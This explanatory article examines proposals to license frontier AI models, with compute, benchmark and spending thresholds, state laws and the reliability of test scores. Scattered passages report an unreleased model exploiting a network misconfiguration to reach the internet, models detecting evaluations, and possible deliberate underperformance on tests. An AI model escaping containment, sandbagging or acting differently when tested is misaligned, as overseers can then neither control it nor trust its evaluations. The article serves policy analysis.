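# Licensing frontier AI models by benchmark score and limiting training compute

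## What licensing and compute limits are meant to do

Under proposals to license frontier AI, a developer would need a premarket licence from the government, which some bills call a permit, before it trains, keeps or releases a frontier model. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, though each law defines the term differently. Other proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model, however safe its developer believes it to be. Supporters of both ideas want the government to act before a dangerous model does harm, because they doubt that a fine or lawsuit afterwards could repair the damage.

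In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The political mood then shifted, and the US federal government now opposes most state regulation of AI development. No US statute requires a licence for a frontier model.

Licensing and compute limits are aimed at large harms. California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, all define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious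 crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

### How a developer makes and releases a frontier model

To train a frontier model, a developer buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips, which work together in data centres. The chips pass an enormous body of text, code and images through the model and repeatedly make tiny adjustments to its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. This takes weeks or months. The developer then fine-tunes the model on narrower material and uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success.

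The total number of arithmetic operations in all this is the model's training compute. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. (FLOP per second measures a chip's speed instead.) The total equals the speed at which each chip does useful work, multiplied by the number of chips and the running time. A hypothetical cluster of 25,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. All three state laws use that figure as their compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total along with the original run.

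A developer can forecast training compute before a run begins because it plans its chips and schedule in advance. Benchmark scores are harder to predict. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that developers or outside evaluators use to score a model, and no one can run it until the model is at least partly trained. A law that applies before training therefore has to rely mainly on compute, while a law that applies before release can use compute, benchmark scores or both.

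Once training ends, the model's weights are a file worth stealing, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. The developer can also use the model for its own coding and research before releasing it to customers. SB 53 treats this internal use separately from deployment, which it defines as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

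Developers release models in two main ways. Most leading US developers keep the weights (the trained parameters) on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows the developer to add filters, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

A legislature can intervene at any of these stages. It could control who obtains the chips, require permission for a large training run, set security rules for stored weights, restrict internal use, or require permission for release. A regulator who waits until release can test the actual model, but by then the developer has spent the money to train it and someone may have stolen the weights. Acting earlier, on chips or training runs, avoids those problems, but the regulator then has to judge a model that nobody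 has seen yet.

### Four legal tools

The least restrictive rule is a duty to publish or report. The developer must describe its safety practices, disclose test results or tell an agency about accidents, and may then go ahead. The state must find and prove any violation afterwards.

Registration adds a condition for doing business and can be worded much like a licence. Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, offices, principal owners and three contacts, but not what the model can do, and the section does not let the state office reject a filing because the model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, which is tiny compared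 with the revenue of any company the law covers.

Under a licensing system, an agency examines the developer's evidence and may refuse permission to proceed. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who also bears any delay. The agency needs criteria for refusing and staff who can apply them. The model bills drafted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, would create this kind of system.

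A compute cap is an upper limit on the compute a developer may use. A developer may train a model above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP if it accepts the duties that follow, but a cap at the same level would prohibit training that model. Officials enforcing a cap need only measure compute and don't have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, so the cap would stop harmless models along with harmful ones.

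### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

Advocates of licensing often point to products that already need approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before its maker can sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that AI should be no different from cars, medicine and nuclear energy. Cars are the weakest example, since US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. The comparison has some force because in each case a failure can kill many people, the buyer cannot judge the product's safety, and the maker knows far more about it than anyone else.

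The analogy between licensing AI models and licensing drugs or aircraft breaks down after approval. Reproducing a pill or an airliner takes a factory, which an agency can inspect or close, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. A model's behavior can also change after the agency tests it, because users can attach new software tools, find prompts that defeat its safeguards or, if they hold the weights, train it further. An approval may therefore be a poor guide to the system people are running six months later.

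The comparison with drug approval also fails before a product is approved, because a model can act while it is still in development. An untested drug in a laboratory freezer threatens nobody outside the building. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an incident in September 2026 in which an unreleased OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A licence that applied only at release would not have covered that model, which is a reason some proposals require permission at the training stage.

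### The case for acting before release, and the case against

The argument for early action is that an open-weight release cannot be undone, so any decision to fix or withhold the model has to come before it. The relevant capabilities have also begun to appear. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Yet government testing before release remains voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that does it, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton points out that developers can withdraw at any time. Sexton adds that the government already decides which models reach the public but has no settled procedure for doing so, as when it blocked an Anthropic model in June 2026. This last point is a good argument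 for a statute but less clearly one for a licence, since Congress could also bring order to the process by limiting what officials may do.

The main argument against licensing is that a government agency would judge badly or slowly, and that the power to refuse could be abused. Sexton concedes much of this. New frontier models appear every few months, while the FDA can take years to reach a decision, and a White House with authority over releases could use it for reasons unrelated to safety. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand these systems and asks who would set the criteria for a safe model. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that responds too early may entrench ineffective policies, and one that waits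 may leave society exposed. The report presents SB 53 as a way out, because it makes companies disclose evidence that later laws can use. That works if the first serious incidents are small enough to learn from. A reporting system will not reassure someone who expects the first one to be a catastrophe, and much of the disagreement over licensing comes from different expectations about how severe it will be.

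### What the states have enacted

The three state laws use the lighter tools, but California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and its successor, SB 53, dropped both provisions. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and those that resembled what companies already did became law.

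California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, share most of their text. They place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they identify and handle dangerous capabilities and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model, so the laws impose no waiting period. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, and developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months.

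| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | no | renewed every two years | renewed every year |
| Independent audit | no | no | yearly, from January 2028 |
| Licence | no | no | no |

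The requirement that developers obey their own frameworks is the closest these laws come to a safety standard. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that breaks its framework, for example by releasing a model with a capability it had written that it would not release, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. However, the developer chooses what to promise, and it may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

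Illinois goes furthest by requiring an annual audit by an outside firm that has no financial interest in the developer and whose fee cannot depend on the result. Earlier versions of the California and New York bills also contained outside checks, but legislators removed them. The Illinois auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and disclosure. This is narrower than assessing whether a model is safe, and the audit clause does not let the auditor or the state hold a model back.

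Only California's law is fully in force as of early December 2026. It took effect on January 1, as scheduled (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York has opened registration ahead of a January 1, 2027 deadline, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. Registration there begins in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Federal law could still displace all three. A bipartisan House draft reported in June would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The dispute was continuing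 at the end of November, with the privacy group EPIC opposing all such efforts (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

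## How a benchmark score becomes a legal trigger

A benchmark threshold is a benchmark score at which a legal duty begins. None of the three state laws sets one, but the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposed one in its plans for a licensing system. CAIP changed its trigger considerably between 2023 and 2025, partly in response to critics, and the successive drafts show most of the difficulties in writing a test score into law.

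CAIP wanted a number because a description would be too vague to enforce. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies obtain a licence before developing "sophisticated general-purpose AI models (e.g., GPT-4)". CAIP supported the idea in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) but argued that a statute would need specific criteria. A developer has to know whether it needs permission before it spends the money, and a court must be able to decide afterwards whether the developer broke the law. A benchmark gives at least a rough measure of what a model can do, which is closer to what a regulator of dangerous capabilities needs to know than how much compute or money went into the model.

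### The 2023 definition

CAIP's first definition dates from its launch in 2023. It had four criteria, and a model that met any one of them counted as frontier AI:

- a score of 70% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics
- training on more than one trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model reads
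- a parameter count above a set number
- a training cost above a set amount

People arguing about the definition online cited different parameter thresholds. Thomas Larsen, CAIP's chief executive at the time, referred to a threshold of 70 billion, while one critic complained about academic models with more than 80 billion. The difference matters because the largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, had about 70 billion parameters. The critic thought cost was the most sensible criterion and $10 million a reasonable threshold.

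A model escaped regulation only if it stayed below all four thresholds. In 2023, the strictest was the one for training data. The largest Llama 2 model scored 68.9% on MMLU, just under the benchmark threshold, but Meta had trained every version of Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so all of them, including the smallest, were frontier AI under CAIP's definition regardless of their scores.

### Larsen's reasons for 70%

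The thresholds gave the law the concrete definition it needed. Larsen wanted that definition to be wide enough to give the licensing agency power over any model that might turn out to be catastrophically risky. He did not think models become dangerous at 70%, and he thought that probably no model then in existence could cause a catastrophe.

Larsen chose exactly where to draw the line by reference to Llama 2, then the best open-weight model. He argued that regulating anything weaker would achieve little, because a person denied such a model could download Llama 2 instead. He thought it plausible that someone could build a model above that level up into something dangerous. He was also concerned that if governments tried to halt AI progress worldwide, developers might keep going by adding capabilities to the best open-weight model available, and he wanted the government to keep its ability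 to stop that model from improving.

The argument about substitutes is a good one, but it ties the threshold to what people can already download, which is not necessarily related to danger. If a foreign company released the weights of a much stronger model, the same reasoning would justify a higher threshold, even if the new model were the first one worth worrying about. Larsen accepted part of this. He expected stronger open-weight models to appear before any such law passed and said CAIP could raise the threshold.

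His other main point was that the agency would refuse far less than the definition allowed it to refuse. Nobody can predict a model's capabilities exactly before training, so a definition that catches every dangerous model will also catch harmless ones. CAIP planned a fast-track exemption for the harmless ones. The wide definition also fitted the group's larger purpose, because officials can only stop projects they have legal authority over. In its launch statement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*, CAIP described its aim as building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government, and it expected that governments might have to prevent unsafe development for several years.

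### Objections and revisions

Critics replied that the threshold was already out of date. Dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 scored above 70%, and one critic called them laughably far from threatening. Their scores were predictable, since the gap of 1.1 percentage points on MMLU is only about 150 questions, which a hobbyist with modest hardware could make up. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, also scored about 70%. Critics also complained that GPT-4 could reach 89% with carefully crafted prompts and allowance for mistakes in the test, so the legal status of a model near the threshold might depend on who ran the test and how.

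Larsen replied to the point about GPT-3.5 that he had deliberately set the threshold well before catastrophe. The sensible margin depends on how quickly danger could follow. One participant thought there was perhaps a 5% chance that a model with 1,000 times the training compute of GPT-3.5 would pose a risk of catastrophe. Someone who believes that has reason to set the legal threshold early, since a legislature may take years to change it. Many of the critics thought the danger was far more remote, so they saw only drawbacks in a wide margin.

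Larsen's distinction between what the agency could refuse and what it would refuse did less to answer the complaint about workload. A search for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, returned 3,276 results at the time. One critic predicted that an agency with thousands of applications for such models would either examine them all, and make itself hated for no benefit, or approve them all without looking. A fast track shortens each application, but developers still have to file, and the agency still has to decide which applications qualify. The broad definition also undercut CAIP's claim that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of AI developers. CAIP amended the claim to say that the rules would reach only a few large laboratories "and people working with their models", a group that numbers many thousands.

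During the argument, Larsen removed the data criterion and promised to exempt open-weight models that were already public, because he agreed that nobody could recall them. He also said that CAIP would move to a tiered system whose lower tiers would require reporting but not a licence. Removing the data criterion was clearly right, because the criterion had covered small models that developers trained on a lot of text to make them cheap to run. The exemption for existing models left open the harder question of how the law should treat new fine-tuned versions of them. Larsen wanted to prevent further advances in open-weight AI, so he could hardly exempt every descendant of Llama 2, but most of his critics were working on those descendants.

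Some critics suggested a relative threshold instead. Once a year, an agency would set the threshold at some percentage of the best existing model's performance, so that the law would always apply only to the leading models. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated, but it would regulate the leading model even if every model were harmless. It would also release a dangerous model from regulation once competitors moved far enough ahead, even though that model could still help someone make a weapon.

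By October 2023 CAIP had taken some of this into account. It still proposed requiring a licence for a system that crossed any one of several thresholds, but it now said the oversight body should adjust the thresholds over time. It also suggested looking at effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in how efficiently algorithms use it.

### The four tiers of the 2024 bill

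The tiers first appeared in the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA). CAIP first posted the bill in March 2024 as *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), describing it as the legislative counterpart to part of an action plan by the consultancy Gladstone AI, and announced it on April 9 in *Release* (2024). Most of the detail here comes from *RTFB* (2024), a clause-by-clause reading by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The bill would create a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, and sort AI systems by how much concern they deserve.

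| Tier | What puts a system in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Low-concern | less than 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | none |
| Medium-concern | at least 10²⁴ FLOP, without meeting the test for a higher tier | registered training plan and monthly tests |
| High-concern | a capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | permits |
| Extremely high-concern | a definition that the agency must write within 12 months | deployment rules that the agency must write within 30 months |

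A medium-concern system becomes high-concern if it reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill's definitions. Mowshowitz cites the list by clause number without naming the tests. The developer must test the system against these benchmarks every month and, if it reaches 80% on any of them, report the result and stop training. The developer then needs separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment.

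RAAIA therefore uses compute to determine which developers have to monitor their models, and benchmark scores to determine which models need permission. This improves on the 2023 definition, under which a 70% score alone brought a model within the licensing agency's power. It also partly answers Mowshowitz's objection in *AI 64 Feel the Mundane Utility*, where he defended compute thresholds and thought everyone understood that benchmark scores would be worse. A reader disagreed, expecting compute thresholds to become outdated suddenly. The reader would have preferred legislators to admit that nobody can yet measure how risky an AI system is, and to commission work on the problem before setting any threshold.

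RAAIA set its compute threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, which was low even for 2024. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters and two trillion training tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The threshold was therefore just above Llama 2, as the 70% score had been, whether or not CAIP intended this. The hypothetical cluster of 25,000 chips that takes months to reach the states' threshold would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Mowshowitz, who supported most of the bill's core ideas, thought the figure should have been higher.

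### One model from registration to the 80% line

Suppose a company rents 2,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, and plans to run them for 150 days. The run will use about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the medium-tier threshold, so the company has to register a training plan before it starts. The plan identifies who is training the model, the maximum compute, the model's purpose and where it will be trained, including any cloud services.

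The company must also state the model's final benchmark scores, which it can only forecast. Mowshowitz found this request odd, but it has some use. If a model scores well above its forecast, its developer does not understand it, and the agency would want to know. RAAIA also lists an applicant's demonstrated ability to forecast capabilities as a factor in permit decisions, so early forecasts could help or hurt the company later.

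In a hypothetical case, the list contains three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. The company forecasts final scores of 79%, 70% and 60%, all below the threshold, and begins training without a permit.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of month 1 | 55% | 34% | 21% |
| End of month 2 | 67% | 47% | 33% |
| End of month 3 | 76% | 58% | 44% |
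| End of month 4 | 82% | 66% | 52% |

At the end of the fourth month, the model scores 82% on the knowledge test. Its average across the three tests is 67%, but passing 80% on one test is enough to change its tier, so the company reports the result and shuts down the run with a fifth of the planned compute unused. If a model scored 79% on all three tests, it would be more capable by most standards, but the company could keep training it. If the knowledge score rose steadily through the month, the model passed 80% about ten days before the test, and the company kept training it without knowing that it had changed tier.

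The company now needs a permit to finish training and another to possess the weights it has already made. RAAIA gives the agency 60 days to evaluate an application, which is 40% of the planned run's length. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, leaving the chips idle for that time would cost about $5.8 million, on top of the $14.4 million planned for the run. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work. It could have avoided the interruption by forecasting 82% at the start and applying for a training permit then. A cautious developer would probably apply at the start whenever its forecast was near the threshold.

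A less cautious developer might try to keep the score down. RAAIA would make it a misdemeanor to intentionally sabotage a benchmark score to get less scrutiny, and Mowshowitz thought it should be a felony. But developers have many ordinary reasons to leave textbooks out of training data or stop a run early, and a prosecutor would have trouble proving that a developer did so to keep the score at 79%.

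A bigger flaw in the monthly schedule is that a fast training run can finish before the first test. With the cluster of 25,000 chips, a company could complete the same 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days. The stop-training rule would then apply to a small company with rented chips but not to a large one with its own data centre. Once a test put the finished model over 80%, the large company would still need permits to possess the weights and to deploy the model, but the government would have lost its chance to intervene during training. Requiring tests at fixed compute intervals, such as every 10²⁴ FLOP, would remove this difference.

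### Exemptions and updates

Even with tiers, a fixed score catches some models that nobody considers dangerous. RAAIA handles these with a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples of eligible systems include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objected that most of these are purposes, while the danger depends on what a system can do, and he doubted that image generators belonged on the list. Jules Robins, whom he quotes, saw a possible loophole for powerful models built for a narrow task. For example, a system that predicts supply and demand extremely well might have to learn a great deal about the rest of the world. A capability test should guard well against this because it ignores what the developer says the model is for, but an exemption by purpose weakens that protection.

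A grandfather clause exempted the existing models that had caused problems in 2023. For later models, the agency would have to review the high-tier thresholds by September 1 each year and correct any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz noticed that the agency would not have to ask whether each threshold was still necessary. He wanted the review to include that question and require the agency to drop any threshold that no longer served a purpose. This matters especially for benchmarks, because scores tend to rise until nearly every new model passes. An 80% threshold that only the leading models reach one year may require permits for routine products a few years later.

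Critics of CAIP's drafts also argued that technical figures didn't belong in a statute. CAIP replied that its model legislation gave the head of the agency full power to change the technical thresholds as algorithms became more efficient. Granting this power in the statute reduces one legal risk. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, warns that if an agency defined "frontier AI" without authorisation from Congress, opponents could challenge the definition under the major questions doctrine. Under that doctrine, courts require clear congressional authorisation for agency decisions of great significance. But a broad grant of power carries its own risk, because the Constitution limits how much lawmaking Congress can delegate. LawAI describes the current test as lenient but notes that some commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it. A bill that gave the agency more specific guidance would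 be safer.

### From test scores to spending

CAIP's next bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), used training spending to decide which developers it covered. As the Center for AI Policy (2025) described it in a release, the law would apply only to the largest general-purpose systems, exempting narrow AI and any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Covered developers would have to hire independent auditors to certify their safeguards against catastrophe. A new Frontier AI Administration would review the audit, and could demand more safeguards, before issuing a deployment permit. Auditors would assess dangerous capabilities only once a developer was covered.

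The change answered the complaints about hobbyists and academics almost completely. The imaginary company with 2,000 chips would spend about $14.4 million on its run, roughly one-seventieth of the $1 billion limit, and would be exempt. Many larger developers would be exempt too. At the same assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, so a developer could cross the compute threshold in all three state laws several times over and still spend less than $1 billion. Spending is also easier to audit than a test score and harder to manipulate by prompting.

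The drawback of this simplicity is that RAIA would not cover a dangerous model from a developer that had found a cheap way to make it. Larsen had defended the broad 2023 definition because he wanted the government to have power over every dangerous model. RAIA leaves that gap so that nearly everyone is left alone, on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will appear first at the companies that spend the most. That assumption seems fair, but it is a much weaker guide to who will have the same capabilities two years later.

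CAIP closed before it could argue for the new version. Its 2024 bill had no congressional sponsors when it came out, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers in two years. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the group described RAIA as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity, but admitted that it was ambitious by congressional standards. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who had succeeded Larsen as executive director, appealed for donations and warned that CAIP would have to close within 30 days without them. The newsletter Transformer soon reported, in *The moratorium fight continues* (2025), that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

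Lawmakers have since both removed and proposed financial triggers. According to the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally included a floor of $100 million in compute costs, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's language. Representative Lori Trahan's federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put developers in its "large" tier if they have more than $50 million in revenue and spend at least $1 billion on AI, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

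Executive Order 14409 brings benchmarks back into federal policy by directing national security officials to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, as the Federation of American Scientists explains in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The order takes a voluntary approach, so a high score does not oblige a developer to seek a licence. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass or fail the tests. In a licensing law, though, secrecy would be a serious defect, because a developer could not find out the threshold in advance, whereas the imaginary company could under RAAIA.

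## Whether benchmark scores are reliable enough for a licensing decision

Researchers built benchmarks to compare models, and the better model usually scores higher even when the scores contain a good deal of error. Error matters more with a licensing threshold, where a point or two may decide whether a developer has to stop a training run. Most of what anyone knows about benchmarks also comes from developers who were trying to do well on them, because companies advertise high scores. A developer just below a licensing threshold would instead prefer to score slightly badly.

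### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. MMLU, the test in CAIP's 2023 definition, became saturated, as benchmarks usually do. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Companies then stopped reporting their MMLU results. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

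Newer tests have saturated faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a reasoning test in March. People could solve every task, while frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic disciplines, has lasted longer. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, so some of the rise may come from the software around the model.

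An 80% threshold would cover very different sets of models depending on which of these three tests it used. On MMLU, it would have covered GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly every leading model since. On ARC-AGI-3, it would have covered nothing in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra by November. On Humanity's Last Exam, it would still exempt Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. RAAIA applied the same 80% to every benchmark on its list, so the choice of benchmarks mattered more than the percentage. The bill also gave its agency 12 months to define the highest tier of concern, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from the bottom of the scale to the top in eight months.

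Saturation does less harm to a licensing threshold than to a ranking. A threshold only has to separate the models above it from those below, and a test can do that even if every model above it scores 99%. But the agency can no longer use the scores to tell a slightly worrying model from a very worrying one.

### Elicitation

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard set-up. The difference lies in elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and software that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Under an 80% threshold, the model would need a permit based on the first score but not the second.

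When a model's score varies with the set-up used to test it, the higher score is the better guide to risk. Customers and people who steal the model will look for whatever set-up works best, and they will have longer to look than the testers had. But a developer that needs a permit if its model scores 80% has no reason to build the better set-up before the test. A statute could specify the tools, the number of attempts and the budget, which would make scores reproducible, but the specified conditions would soon be out of date. It could instead require developers to make a serious effort to elicit the model's best performance, which is closer to the purpose of the test but much harder to check.

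Another option is to test on the standard set-up and lower the threshold to leave a margin. For Astra the gap was almost 30 points, so an 80% threshold would have had to drop to about 50%. At that level the law would also cover many models that could not reach 80% with any amount of elicitation.

### Leaked questions and deliberate underperformance

Once a benchmark's questions are on the internet, they can end up in training data, and a model can then reproduce the answers without being able to work them out. MMLU's answer key contains mistakes, which give a crude way to detect this. A model that scored 97% would have to match some of those mistakes, which it could hardly do by reasoning.

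When test questions leak into a model's training data, they raise its score without raising its ability, so the main effect of a leak under a licensing law would be to require licences for harmless models. That burden falls on the developer, which therefore has good reason to filter test questions out of its data. A threshold improves incentives in this one respect. But if the developer filters a little more widely, it also removes the textbooks from which a model would learn the subject.

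Deliberate underperformance is the more serious problem because it could let a dangerous model through. A developer might train a model to do badly on material that looks like a test, or might test it carelessly. RAAIA would have made intentional sabotage a crime, but careless testing is hard to distinguish from testing on a modest budget. Training might also unintentionally lead a model to perform worse when it detects an evaluation. Models do detect evaluations. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心 [Machine Heart], 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored highest for evaluation awareness of the four models in one set of Anthropic's audits. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model behaves in use as it did in the test, although this result does not show that Fable 5.2 conceals any ability.

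### Sampling error

Even an honest test of an unchanging model gives a slightly different score each time, because any set of questions is a sample. Suppose a model's true score is 78%, meaning the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On a test of 1,000 fresh questions, the standard error is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

A result of 80% is only about one and a half standard errors above the true score. By the exact binomial calculation, the model reaches 80% on about 6.7% of such tests. RAAIA requires a test every month. Over twelve independent tests, the chance that the model reaches 80% at least once is

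1 − 0.9328¹² ≈ 0.57.

The model is more likely than not to cross the threshold within a year, even if it doesn't improve. A model with a true score of 82% has about a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one test, but only about a 0.2% chance of doing so twice in a row. Repeated testing therefore makes false alarms more likely, but soon catches models that an earlier test missed. A regulator who mainly fears missing a dangerous model could accept this, but the developer would have to stop a training run because of a chance result.

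An agency could easily reduce this error. If it required a second test with new questions to confirm any result above 80%, the chance of a false alarm over the year would fall from 57% to about 5%. If each test had 10,000 questions instead of 1,000, the model would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 80% on a given test. Reusing the same 1,000 questions each month would not help, because a model that happened to do well on those questions would do well on them every time.

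Random error in scores is harder to reduce on tests of long practical tasks. Breaking into a simulated company network may take a model hours, and experts have to build each network, so a test may contain only 100 tasks. On a test that size, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring at least 80%.

### General skill and specific danger

A precise score can still measure the wrong abilities. The state laws target weapons, serious crimes and loss of control, whereas MMLU and ARC-AGI-3 measure knowledge and reasoning. These abilities probably increase along with the dangerous ones, but not always by the same amount. Two models with the same general score could differ greatly in biology if one developer had removed most of the virology from its training data.

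A low percentage score can also understate danger. If a model finds a serious flaw in a widely used operating system on 2% of its attempts, it scores only 2% on a test of that skill. But an attacker who runs it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A sensible licensing threshold for such a skill may therefore be close to zero.

Some dangers appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff found failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. It then turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict all of a model's behavior. This is a problem for any licence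 that depends on a test before release, whatever the test measures.

### Secret tests and tests of dangerous capabilities

The most direct remedy is to test for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or planning the steps of a laboratory procedure. A high score would then itself be a reason for concern. But models usually learn to refuse such requests, so testers would need a version without that training to measure what the model can do. They would also need specialists to write and grade the tasks, and they would have to keep much of the material secret because a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of the information needed to make weapons.

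Keeping the questions secret would also prevent leaks, though it would do little about a model that can tell when it is being tested. To let developers plan ahead, an agency could publish the syllabus, sample questions and the pass mark, as examination boards do, but not the actual questions. It would then have to make each new set of questions as hard as the one before. A set that was two points easier would cause more false alarms than sampling error does.

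### Combined indexes and relative thresholds

An agency could avoid relying on one test by combining many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines benchmark scores using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. The method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, from whatever results are available. As old tests saturate, Epoch can therefore add harder ones without starting a new scale.

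The index scores are themselves uncertain. Data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model exceeded it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduces a method that gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. With such estimates, a statute could require a permit when the probability of exceeding the threshold passes some level, which would account for uncertainty that a single score leaves out. A fixed threshold would still go out of date, and sooner than before, because the best score rose almost twice as fast in the most recent two years Epoch studied as in the previous two.

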